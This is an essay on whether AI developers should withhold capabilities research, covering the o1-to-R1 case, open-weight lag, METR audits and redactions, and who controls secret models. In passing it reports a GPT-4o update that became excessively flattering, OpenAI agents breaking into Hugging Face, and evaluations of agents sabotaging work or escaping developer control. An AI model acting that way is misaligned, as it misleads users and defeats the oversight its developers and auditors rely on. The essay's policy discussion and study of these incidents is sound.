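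Conjecture replies that nobody can remove an overhang without advancing capabilities, because finding everything that today's models can do also shows developers what to build into the next ones. Conjecture compares each advance to rolling a die that gets more heavily loaded against humanity as capabilities improve. A technique that is safe with one model may be dangerous with its successor, and developers have no theory for predicting at what point it becomes dangerous.

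This reply is strongest when using up an overhang attracts new resources. ChatGPT, for example, revealed abilities that many people hadn't known language models had, but it also brought in investment that paid for stronger ones. If a hidden ability were certain to come out within a year, and revealing it now would change nothing else, revealing it would give people a useful warning and do little harm. On the other hand, if the hidden ability is the last thing a developer needs to build a dangerous system, revealing it early is simply harmful.

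The worry about sudden jumps is also a better reason to show people what AI can do than to publish how it works. Altman makes a similar case for OpenAI's "iterative deployment", which means releasing each new level of capability so that society can adapt to it. OpenAI profits from releasing products, so its judgement should be treated with some caution. Still, a company can let the public use a model while keeping the training method secret. This reduces the surprise without showing rivals how to achieve the same result, though they do learn that it is possible.

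### Whether the time is worth having

Even if secrecy gains 5.7 months, the extra time helps only if safety researchers can use it. Soares suggests they could, because he expects the problem to be serial, meaning that researchers can't clear up some confusions until they have cleared up others. If so, hiring twice as many people wouldn't halve the time needed, and money couldn't easily replace the extra months.

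Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers have systems much closer to being dangerous. They could then, for instance, study deception in a model that actually deceives people. On this view, an extra month in 2018 was worth little because few people were working to reduce the risk. An extra month would be worth far more if it came between the first models that clearly show the problem and the first that could cause a catastrophe.

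These views conflict less than they seem to. Theoretical work may need many years and experimental work may need the latest models, so the value of a delay depends on which kind of work is needed. Both views give some reason to withhold a method that would shorten the final stage before dangerous systems arrive, but only Soares's gives much reason to have withheld one in 2018.

In doubtful cases, Conjecture would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to advance capabilities. It addresses people who see more than a 10 per cent chance that AI leads to catastrophe. It compares speeding up AI to theft, which most people would excuse only in extreme circumstances. It adds that capability research brings investment and prestige, so people will find plausible-sounding arguments for it whether or not it is wise.

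Conjecture also points out that a single group can advance capabilities without anyone else's agreement. Suppose ten groups hold the same dangerous result, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. This is a good reason for groups to consult each other and distrust their own optimism. It also means one group's silence achieves little if the other nine decide separately.

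How high to set the burden of proof and who should bear it are value judgements. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases soon might place it on those who want delay. Soares writes that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to human extinction. He supports delay because he thinks a later start is a small loss in exchange for a better chance of survival.

The following rough calculation counts only people alive today. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, a delay of 5.7 months would mean about 14 million more deaths. The delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people by about 0.2 percentage points. Even with a very hopeful view of AI, then, the decision depends mostly on whether secrecy would delay dangerous systems, and whether safety researchers would reduce the risk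 by that much in the extra months.

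## Whether withholding research slows other developers

Withholding a method slows competitors only if getting it another way would take them longer than reading the paper and implementing it. They have several other ways to get it, and the resulting delay ranges from years to almost nothing.

### How withheld methods spread

Other researchers may independently discover a method that a developer withholds. The British government eventually disclosed that mathematicians at GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, had invented the main techniques of public-key cryptography in 1973 and 1974. These techniques let people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Academics in the United States, who knew nothing of this work, published equivalent techniques in 1976 and 1977, so secrecy gave GCHQ a lead of two to four years. The lead may be shorter in AI, because a great many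 people are looking for cheaper ways to train it, whereas few were working on GCHQ's problem in the early 1970s.

Staff also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Pilz and colleagues observed that once the leading developers stopped publishing their methods, improvements in efficiency spread mainly this way. Californian courts generally won't enforce a contract that bars an employee from joining a competitor. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It made Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on ChatGPT and OpenAI's first reasoning model, chief scientist of its new AI laboratory. About nine months later, Meta released Muse Spark. Epoch AI gave it a score of 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), one point below GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released the month before. Meta was also spending tens of billions of dollars on chips, so the new staff probably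 explain only part of the model's performance.

Theft can be much quicker. In 2022 and 2023 Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied some of the company's AI code into the Notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his own account. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that Ding got caught only because he made other mistakes, such as promptly starting prominent companies in China. Nobody has shown how much the code helped anyone there. More recently, security testers looking for weaknesses got into Anthropic's Slack, where staff discuss their work, through flaws in other companies' software, as Zvi reports in *AI #192*. A thief could have used the same route to steal methods.

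Competitors can also work out some details from a released product. When a language model chooses a token, its last layer multiplies a vector of h numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The number h is the network's width. There may be 100,000 scores, but they can vary in only h independent ways. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities collected enough scores through OpenAI's paid service to count those ways and so find h, which OpenAI had kept secret. This cost less than $20 for two of OpenAI's older models. OpenAI then changed the service to make the method harder to use. A network's width is a minor secret, and no similar method reveals how a company trained the network.

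Finally, a competitor can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford published Alpaca, a small version of Meta's LLaMA trained on 52,000 answers from one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. The answers cost less than $500, and OpenAI had released that GPT-3.5 model three and a half months before Alpaca came out. Researchers at Berkeley later found that such copies imitated the original's style much better than its accuracy. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital argues in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that this kind of copying now helps Chinese developers most when they already have a strong model and need to close the remaining gap. It adds that copying doesn't fully explain their success, because they also have excellent researchers and plenty of compute.

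### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, and released a preview. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering. A graph showed accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rising steadily with more of this training and with more time to think. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

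OpenAI did not say which algorithm it used, what problems it trained the model on or how it scored the answers. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

Even so, competitors learned that reinforcement learning on long reasoning would improve a model, that the gains continued as compute increased, and roughly what score to aim for. A research manager who had doubted the idea now had good reason to assign people and chips to it.

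Other developers still had to find a way to build a model like OpenAI's o1. One popular guess was that OpenAI used a second model to grade each step of o1's reasoning. Another was that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps, as chess programs search through moves. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried both methods and later reported that neither had worked well enough at large scale.

DeepSeek succeeded with something simpler, an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it had published in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program gives each a reward, for example 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

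advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes tokens in correct answers more probable and tokens in wrong ones less probable. No person or model has to judge the individual steps. DeepSeek applied this to an ordinary pretrained model, and its accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The model also learned to write longer and longer reasoning, because that led to more correct answers.

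DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1. It released the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, along with the weights and a paper describing the method. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, against 79.2 for the version of o1 that OpenAI was then selling. On the same day another Chinese company, Moonshot, published a similar method for its own model, Kimi k1.5. Two companies had therefore found a working method within about four months of learning that one existed.

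That was quick by earlier standards. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which also finds that R1 had not fully caught up on WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning problems. R1 was also less useful in practice than its contest scores suggested. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody did any economically valuable work with it, which is surely an exaggeration. They contrast R1 with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, Chinese models from the summer of 2026 that they consider capable of many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable.

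OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. Such outputs may well have been in DeepSeek's pretraining text, but they don't easily explain the jump from 15.6 to 71 per cent, because the training that produced it used problems with checkable answers, and o1's reasoning was hidden.

OpenAI gained less than the four months by withholding the method, because DeepSeek would have needed some time to collect problems and train a model even if OpenAI had published everything. If that work had taken six weeks, withholding the method gained OpenAI less than three months. Keeping the result itself secret may have gained more time, because competitors had only rumours of a reasoning project at OpenAI until it announced o1. But OpenAI could hardly have sold o1 without revealing that it worked.

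By publishing, DeepSeek also ended the secret for the other companies that held it, as any one of them could have done. DeepSeek showed that other developers could skip reinforcement learning by training on answers from R1. An open model with 32 billion parameters reached 72.6 per cent on the AIME this way, compared with 47 per cent when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly.

### How far behind open-weight models are

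R1 is one case, and Epoch AI measures the lag across many models. In a May 2026 note in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimate that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and 7 points. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same week as Kimi K2.6, scored 158.2.

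The true lag is probably longer. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month lag would really be nearly eight months. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow photographs of people assembling IKEA furniture. Companies also finish and use models internally before releasing them, so release dates understate a leader's advantage.

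A lag in months also measures only how long ago closed models reached a score that open models have now matched. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 became the first closed model to do so. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already stood at 60 by then, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long an open model will take to reach that score.

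It is also unclear how far China lags in particular abilities. Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on important benchmarks, as Axios reports in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Amodei may still have been right, because a model can do well on general benchmarks and be much worse at breaking into computers.

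Even a perfect measurement of the lag wouldn't show how much of it comes from secrecy, because it could also come from a shortage of chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods should be about a year behind. The measured lag is shorter than that, which suggests followers partly make up for having fewer chips by copying the leader's outputs, finding efficient methods of their own or avoiding approaches the leader has already shown to be unpromising.

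A company can also publish a model's weights while keeping its training data and methods secret, and some developers of closed models are further behind than the best open models. To isolate the effect of secrecy, Epoch AI would need to know how far behind the same companies would be if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published everything. If a shortage of chips would still leave them three months behind, secrecy accounts for only one month of the four-month gap.

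Secrecy has at least not stopped new competitors from appearing. In the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave noted that the number of developers at or near the frontier was growing. He had not considered this inevitable, because training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars and companies no longer published even basic facts about their models.

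### Cheaper training helps leaders and followers

Pilz and colleagues use a model of AI costs to explain how a capability can spread without the leader losing its lead. As chips and methods improve, any given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it, which they call the access effect. The same improvements let the richest developer do more with its existing budget, which they call the performance effect. A smaller company may therefore match last year's best result just as the leader achieves a better one.

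Withholding a method therefore has different effects depending on whether the discoverer uses it. Suppose everyone's effective compute grows tenfold a year. The leader has 10 times as much as a smaller company and 1,000 times as much as a university, and a dangerous ability requires 10 times the leader's current level. Someone then finds a method that triples effective compute, which is equivalent to 5.7 months of growth. The table shows how many months it takes until each developer can train a model with the ability.

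| | Leader | Smaller company | University |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody uses the method | 12.0 | 24.0 | 48.0 |
| Everyone uses it | 6.3 | 18.3 | 42.3 |
| Only the leader uses it | 6.3 | 24.0 | 48.0 |

If the leader finds the method and uses it, the first dangerous model arrives at the same time whether or not the leader publishes. Secrecy only lengthens the time the smaller company takes to catch up, from 12 months to 17.7. The first dangerous model arrives later only if the discoverer neither publishes the method nor uses it, which is easy for a research institute that trains no large models but difficult for a company that needs to sell them.

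Heim and Pilz use "critical period" to mean the time between the leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to many others. The leader could use this time to protect people, for example by using its own model to find security flaws so that software companies can fix them before others exploit them with weaker models. In the last row of the table, the leader has 30 times the smaller company's effective compute when that company acquires the dangerous capability. That advantage may help greatly in computer security but little against biological weapons, because a better model can't necessarily find a cure for something designed with a weaker model's help.

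The protection also depends on how performance and danger relate to compute. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s. After that the leaders had almost nothing left to gain, and everyone else could catch up. Some dangerous abilities may also need little compute. DeepMind's protein predictor AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. If a specialised biological model of that size were dangerous, a university could train it as soon as it learned the method, and the long wait in the table's last column would disappear.

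In the basic model, all developers get the same methods at the same time and their budgets stay constant. Pilz and colleagues drop both assumptions later in the paper. Leading companies have raised their budgets faster than others, and some also design their own chips and keep their methods secret, so their advantage can grow. These things happened together, which is another reason the size of the lead is weak evidence about the effect of any one of them.

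### Are secrets worth guarding more closely?

Aschenbrenner argues that the leading American companies should guard their methods at least as urgently as their weights. He estimates that methods improve about 3.2-fold a year, with further gains after pretraining. He expects that having the secrets will give a country an advantage equivalent to 10 to 100 times as much compute. By comparison, he guesses that American restrictions on chip exports raise the cost of compute in China about threefold.

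Aschenbrenner thinks companies could keep these secrets. Thousands of people had access to the most important ones in 2024, but he believes only a few dozen need to know how to implement any particular breakthrough, and a company could vet and monitor them. Trading firms keep profitable strategies secret, although an employee could reveal one in an hour's conversation. He accepts that strict security might slow American research by a tenth, but considers this worthwhile to keep the rest of it from China. He wants a lead of one or two years, so that developers can pause to make their systems safe and still be ahead.

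The comparison with trading firms is imperfect because a trading firm can profit from a strategy while keeping it secret, but an AI company has to advertise what its new model can do. A 10- to 100-fold advantage would also require secrets to last two to four years, with methods improving 3.2-fold a year. If competitors find each method after four months, as they did with o1's, the leader's advantage from secrecy is only about 1.5-fold. Even if methods improved tenfold a year, it would be about 2.2-fold.

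Aschenbrenner predicted that without much better security, American companies would leak their most important breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He expected reinforcement learning to be one of them, and thought that without it China would be stuck once useful text ran out. DeepSeek published its reinforcement learning method for R1 about seven months later. As far as anyone has shown, DeepSeek developed the method through its own research, which better security at American companies would not have prevented. Better security could still protect secrets that are harder to guess, and it would certainly help protect weights.

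Aschenbrenner's example is a measurement that the physicist Enrico Fermi made in 1940 of how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. The result suggested that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor, and Fermi's colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish it. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe made the same measurement, got it wrong and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. With no published figure to correct the mistake, the German project turned to heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner says doomed it. Some historians doubt this, because another German physicist soon traced the problem to impurities and the army decided that purer graphite would cost too much.

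Whatever its effect on the war, the episode suggests that a secret is safest when competitors have already tried the idea and wrongly rejected it. The Germans had one faulty measurement and little reason to repeat it. AI developers might make a similar mistake if they tested an idea only on small models. DeepSeek also began with ideas that failed, but it knew from o1 that some version of the approach must work, and it could score each new attempt within days or weeks.

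Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, expects secrets of all kinds to become harder to keep. In a talk published on 13 November 2026, he said that confidentiality would become a less effective defence, according to the Japanese business site ITmedia's *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない？* ("Does hiding technology no longer work in the age of AI?"). The article explains that once AI automates research, a company can arrive at a competitor's technology without stealing anything. The law may also offer less protection. A trade-secrets lawyer told Bloomberg Government (*AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics*, 2026) that AI will make more information so easy to obtain that courts will not treat it as a secret.

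Some evidence suggests that AI can find withheld results. In early 2025 José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked Google's AI co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. His team had spent years finding the answer and had not yet published it. Within two days the system's top suggestion matched the team's conclusion. However, the system had access to a 2023 paper in which the team had published an important part of the answer. A company that withholds one result but publishes the work leading up to it may be making the withheld result easier to find than it realizes.

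Better AI researchers would also help the leader find new secrets. Suppose a company makes 12 useful discoveries a year and each stays secret for 12 months. At any time it knows 12 things its competitors don't. If AI doubles everyone's speed, the company makes 24 discoveries a year and each stays secret for 6 months. It still knows 12 things they don't, but its lead has shrunk from 12 months to 6, which leaves less room for safety work that takes a fixed number of months.

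To keep up in this way, competitors need chips as much as they need AI researchers. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute can do few very large training runs, so a method whose benefit appears only at that scale could stay secret much longer than the method behind o1 did.

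## What secrecy costs

Secrecy gains a few months, but the facts that would help a competitor are often the ones outsiders need to judge how dangerous a company's models are. Secrecy can also hurt the company itself, because fewer people can catch its mistakes.

### Claims outsiders can't check

For its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR sent the company a full report of about 100 pages on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, including that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But METR warned that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal", ETV Bharat reports.

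METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its conclusions depended on the missing parts. It also printed a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, according to a German version of its text on uncutnews.ch, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* ("AI development is advancing ever faster"). Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to fit it together. This makes the redactions more harmful. An honest summary would be a fair substitute for the evidence if it all pointed one way, but when people who have seen the evidence disagree about what it means, a reader with only the summary can't tell who is right.

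Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of what might slow the research down, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers have only METR's tentative judgement that a shortage of chips for experiments won't soon end the acceleration.

Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, defended the redactions on the day METR published. He said the details were commercially sensitive and that disclosing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

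The safety part of this defence is plausible. Suppose, hypothetically, that the full report showed that two-thirds of the acceleration came from AI agents writing practice problems for reinforcement learning, and almost none from new network designs. A rival could move its staff and chips to writing practice problems the next day and skip months of failed attempts at the alternatives. But the same redactions protected Anthropic's profits while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Readers can't tell which reason explains any particular redaction.

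Anthropic has also left out information that the roadmap defence doesn't cover. In its August risk report, it told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, a claim that Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) passed on to investors. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, though Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Saying "roughly two" would have given a competitor almost no help.

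On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic asking for METR's unredacted report. Faisal (2026) writes in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that Byrne gave the company until 4 December to supply it or explain each redaction. Such explanations could at least show which redactions were made for safety and which for profit.

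### What developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each developer out of 100 on how much it discloses about matters such as training data, compute, testing and use. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and how people use their models. IBM scored 95, but Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14.

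The scores fell partly because the researchers changed many of the questions and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Scores within the 2025 edition are easier to interpret. DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. All three had published the weights of major models for anyone to download, but outsiders still knew little about how the companies had made those models. According to Anews, a separate Stanford publication, the 2026 AI Index, found that the most advanced models are now the least transparent.

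For someone who favours secrecy, a low score isn't always bad. A company earns points on the index for describing its training data, which helps rivals, and for reporting how it deals with misuse, which mostly doesn't. A developer could reasonably withhold the details of its data and publish its handling of misuse, but the total score doesn't show whether it has done so.

### Mistakes that stay inside

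The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that secrecy eventually weakens the organisation that practises it. He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people protect for the sake of prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals. In a secret project, critics can't call on outside experts, so the side with more political strength usually wins. Kantrowitz thought the damage built up slowly, and that a project like the wartime development of the atomic bomb could succeed because its scientists still had habits formed in open research.

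Kantrowitz offered few examples. One was a complaint by Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency. Inman objected to open research on codes because a handful of mathematicians with no access to secrets might reveal weaknesses in them to other countries. That would be a danger only if those countries' secret agencies were likely to miss the weaknesses, and Kantrowitz asked whether the NSA might be likely to miss them too.

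In 1993 the American government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting officials with a warrant decode them. The NSA had designed the encryption in secret. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that only a 16-bit checksum protected the part of each message that gave officials access. Because there were only 65,536 possible checksums, a user could try fake versions of that part until one passed, and then make calls that officials couldn't decode.

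However, the NSA's history is also evidence against gradual decay. By the mid-1970s, after more than twenty years of secret work, the agency knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack codes that academics didn't publish until around 1990. Private companies develop most of their products in secret without obviously getting worse at it. Kantrowitz is probably right that secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct, but there is little evidence that this problem grows over time.

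The harm from keeping AI research secret depends partly on what kind of mistake goes uncorrected. Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend most extra compute on larger models was wrong, and Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked for a competitor, could correct it because OpenAI had published it. If both groups had kept their findings secret, developers might have wasted compute for longer, which would please someone who wants AI to progress more slowly. Mistakes in training methods also put a company at a competitive disadvantage, because they make its model worse. But a company that wrongly believes its model is safe may not notice the mistake until there is an accident.

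Outsiders have found weaknesses in safety work when companies let them look. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, using material the public hadn't seen, and judged that the company hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarseness of the questions. For a later version, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also saw results from Anthropic's internal monitoring and five passages that the company had cut from the public text.

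Errors can reach the public when outsiders can't check for them. OpenAI's tests failed to catch an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering to its users. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* suggests that outside experts might have spotted the problem, though this is speculation. Google published its safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, so outside experts had no chance to help before the release.

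### Who controls a secret model

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo expects that, by default, the first company to build AGI will keep it internal for a while and use it to speed up further research. A small safety team under pressure to move fast would then have to keep the system under control, while most of the world's experts wouldn't know it existed. A few executives, and perhaps a few officials, would also control something like a huge workforce of brilliant researchers before legislatures, courts or voters could respond.

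As progress gets faster, the same period of secrecy hides more progress. Anthropic's models used to gain about 13.6 points a year on the company's own capability index. If Anthropic had kept each model private for six months, the public would have been about 7 points behind. At 1.9 times that pace, the gap would be about 13 points.

People who favour secrecy can reply that publishing a training method would mainly help a few rich companies and governments, and would give little power to ordinary citizens, who don't own data centres. They may also prefer that a dangerous model have one careful owner rather than several careless ones.

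This is a good reply if the question is whether to publish methods, but Kokotajlo mainly worries that people won't know a system exists or what it can do. In 2024 he and Dean Ball, who later became a White House adviser on AI, proposed that companies disclose the capabilities of models still in development, the goals they train models to follow and their reasons for thinking the models are safe. They also wanted legal protection for employees who report dangers. None of this requires a company to publish its training recipe, though the disclosures would still give something away, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 did.

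A longer lead gives a careful company more time to make its models safe, but also more time to use them before anyone else can match them. When Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, which could find serious security flaws, it gave access to a small group of organisations so that they could prepare their defences. That probably protected many people, but Anthropic decided which organisations got access.

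### Science without access

Outside researchers can usually study a closed model only through its answers. They can't examine the numbers inside the network to see how it represents a false statement, or retrain it freely to find out whether a dangerous ability comes back. The company can also withdraw the model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a programming model that researchers had used in about a hundred papers. The shutdown would have made those experiments impossible to repeat. After complaints, OpenAI agreed to keep Codex available to researchers.

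Scientists in other fields also lose access to AI tools when research is kept secret. Google DeepMind had published the code for AlphaFold 2, but in May 2024 it described AlphaFold 3, which can also predict how proteins bind to other molecules, without releasing the code. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the system to develop drugs. Other scientists could use it only through a website, which initially allowed ten predictions a day and handled a limited set of small molecules. More than a thousand people signed a letter of protest. DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use in November, after scientists had gone about six months without full use of it. By then, other groups had already built similar systems.

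*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, makes the strongest general case for openness. They argue that open weights let more people decide how a model should behave, make it harder for a few companies to dominate the market, and allow safety research that needs access to a model's internals. People can also run an open model on their own computers, so a hospital could use one without sending patients' records to an AI company.

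Kapoor and colleagues accept that criminals can use open models too, but ask how much risk these models add to what people could already do. To assess the added risk of biological weapons, for example, a researcher would describe the threat, work out how dangerous it is without open models, and check which defences already exist. The researcher would then look for evidence of additional risk, ask how easily people could defend against it, and state any assumptions. A test in which a model gives people useful information about a virus shows little about added risk unless others try the same task with a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to earlier studies of misuse and found too little evidence to say how much open models added to the risk in several areas, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

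That conclusion was fair for the models of early 2024, but it can't be applied to current ones. Anthropic and OpenAI later warned that their models were close to being able to help non-experts make biological weapons, and open models have trailed closed ones by months. A lack of evidence that a model is dangerous also doesn't show that it is safe, which matters when a release can't be undone. The benefits that Kapoor and colleagues describe have held up better, but most of them come from publishing weights, so they only indirectly support publishing a training method.

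A compromise is to release older models for research. These are useful for studying how networks store facts, since last year's network does that in much the same way as this year's. They are less useful for studying problems that appear only in the most capable models, and Christiano expects those problems to matter most.

### Bostrom on the short and long run

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, tried to separate these effects in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He concluded that more openness is probably good for society in most cases in the short run. One company's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it, so more people benefit from better and cheaper products when more companies have it.

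In the long run, however, openness could make the race closer around the time someone builds very advanced AI. A careful developer might want to spend six months on safety tests before using its new system. With a year's lead, it can do so and still be first, but if openness has cut that lead to one month, a competitor will win unless the developer cuts the tests short. Bostrom therefore thought that openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities might be harmful in the long run, but that openness about safety techniques and developers' goals was probably good in both the short and the long run.

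He also pointed out that the answer depends partly on whose welfare counts. People alive now may benefit from getting advanced AI sooner, even at some extra risk. Someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might live in the future will usually care much more about avoiding a catastrophe than about a few years' delay.

Bostrom recommends openness about safety information and caution about capabilities information. This distinction holds up well, but METR's redactions show a difficulty with it, because evidence about how fast Anthropic is improving its models is information about both.

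### Telling auditors but not rivals

Disclosure to auditors is meant to avoid this conflict. An outside group signs a confidentiality agreement, sees the evidence and publishes its conclusions. The company redacts whatever would help competitors, and the auditors then say whether anything important is missing.

This has worked several times. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and found that the company had generally represented its evidence clearly. OpenAI cut some details from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but Sato, commenting on it, said none of the cuts affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating outside their developers'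 control. It said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* adds that deeper access let METR put a limit on the risk without the caveats it had needed in earlier projects.

The November assessment probably went differently because it dealt with how agents misbehaved and how staff monitor them, and a competitor gains little from learning that about another company. But the evidence on why Anthropic's research has sped up is close to a list of the methods that work. Auditing therefore informs the public least about whether AI is accelerating its own development.

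Companies also have power over the auditors. In October 2026 Reuters reported on negotiations over "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the laboratories (published in The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Amodei had said that they should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. Yet two people familiar with the talks said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

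Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI redacts confidential information but said it doesn't seek approval over whole reports. Evaluators can say if it has made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

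The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, since an evaluator who knows one company's methods could take them to another. One proposal would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make the companies harder to compare, and few groups can do the evaluations.

Even without a formal veto, evaluators have a reason to soften their criticism, because a company can decline to invite them back. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's feedback had not led them to remove anything else they considered important. But they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging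 companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A government could make these conditions compulsory, so that evaluators would not need an invitation. Britain hasn't done this. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asks developers to be open about risks and offers them independent evaluation by the government's AI Security Institute, which they can refuse.

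## Which research to withhold

A company that shows its evidence to auditors still has to decide what to tell everyone else. It can describe a result without releasing the code, release a small model and keep the larger ones private, wait six months before publishing, or show the details only to people it trusts.

### Attackers and defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) propose that the decision to publish a result should depend on whether publication would help people who want to misuse it more than it would help people trying to stop them.

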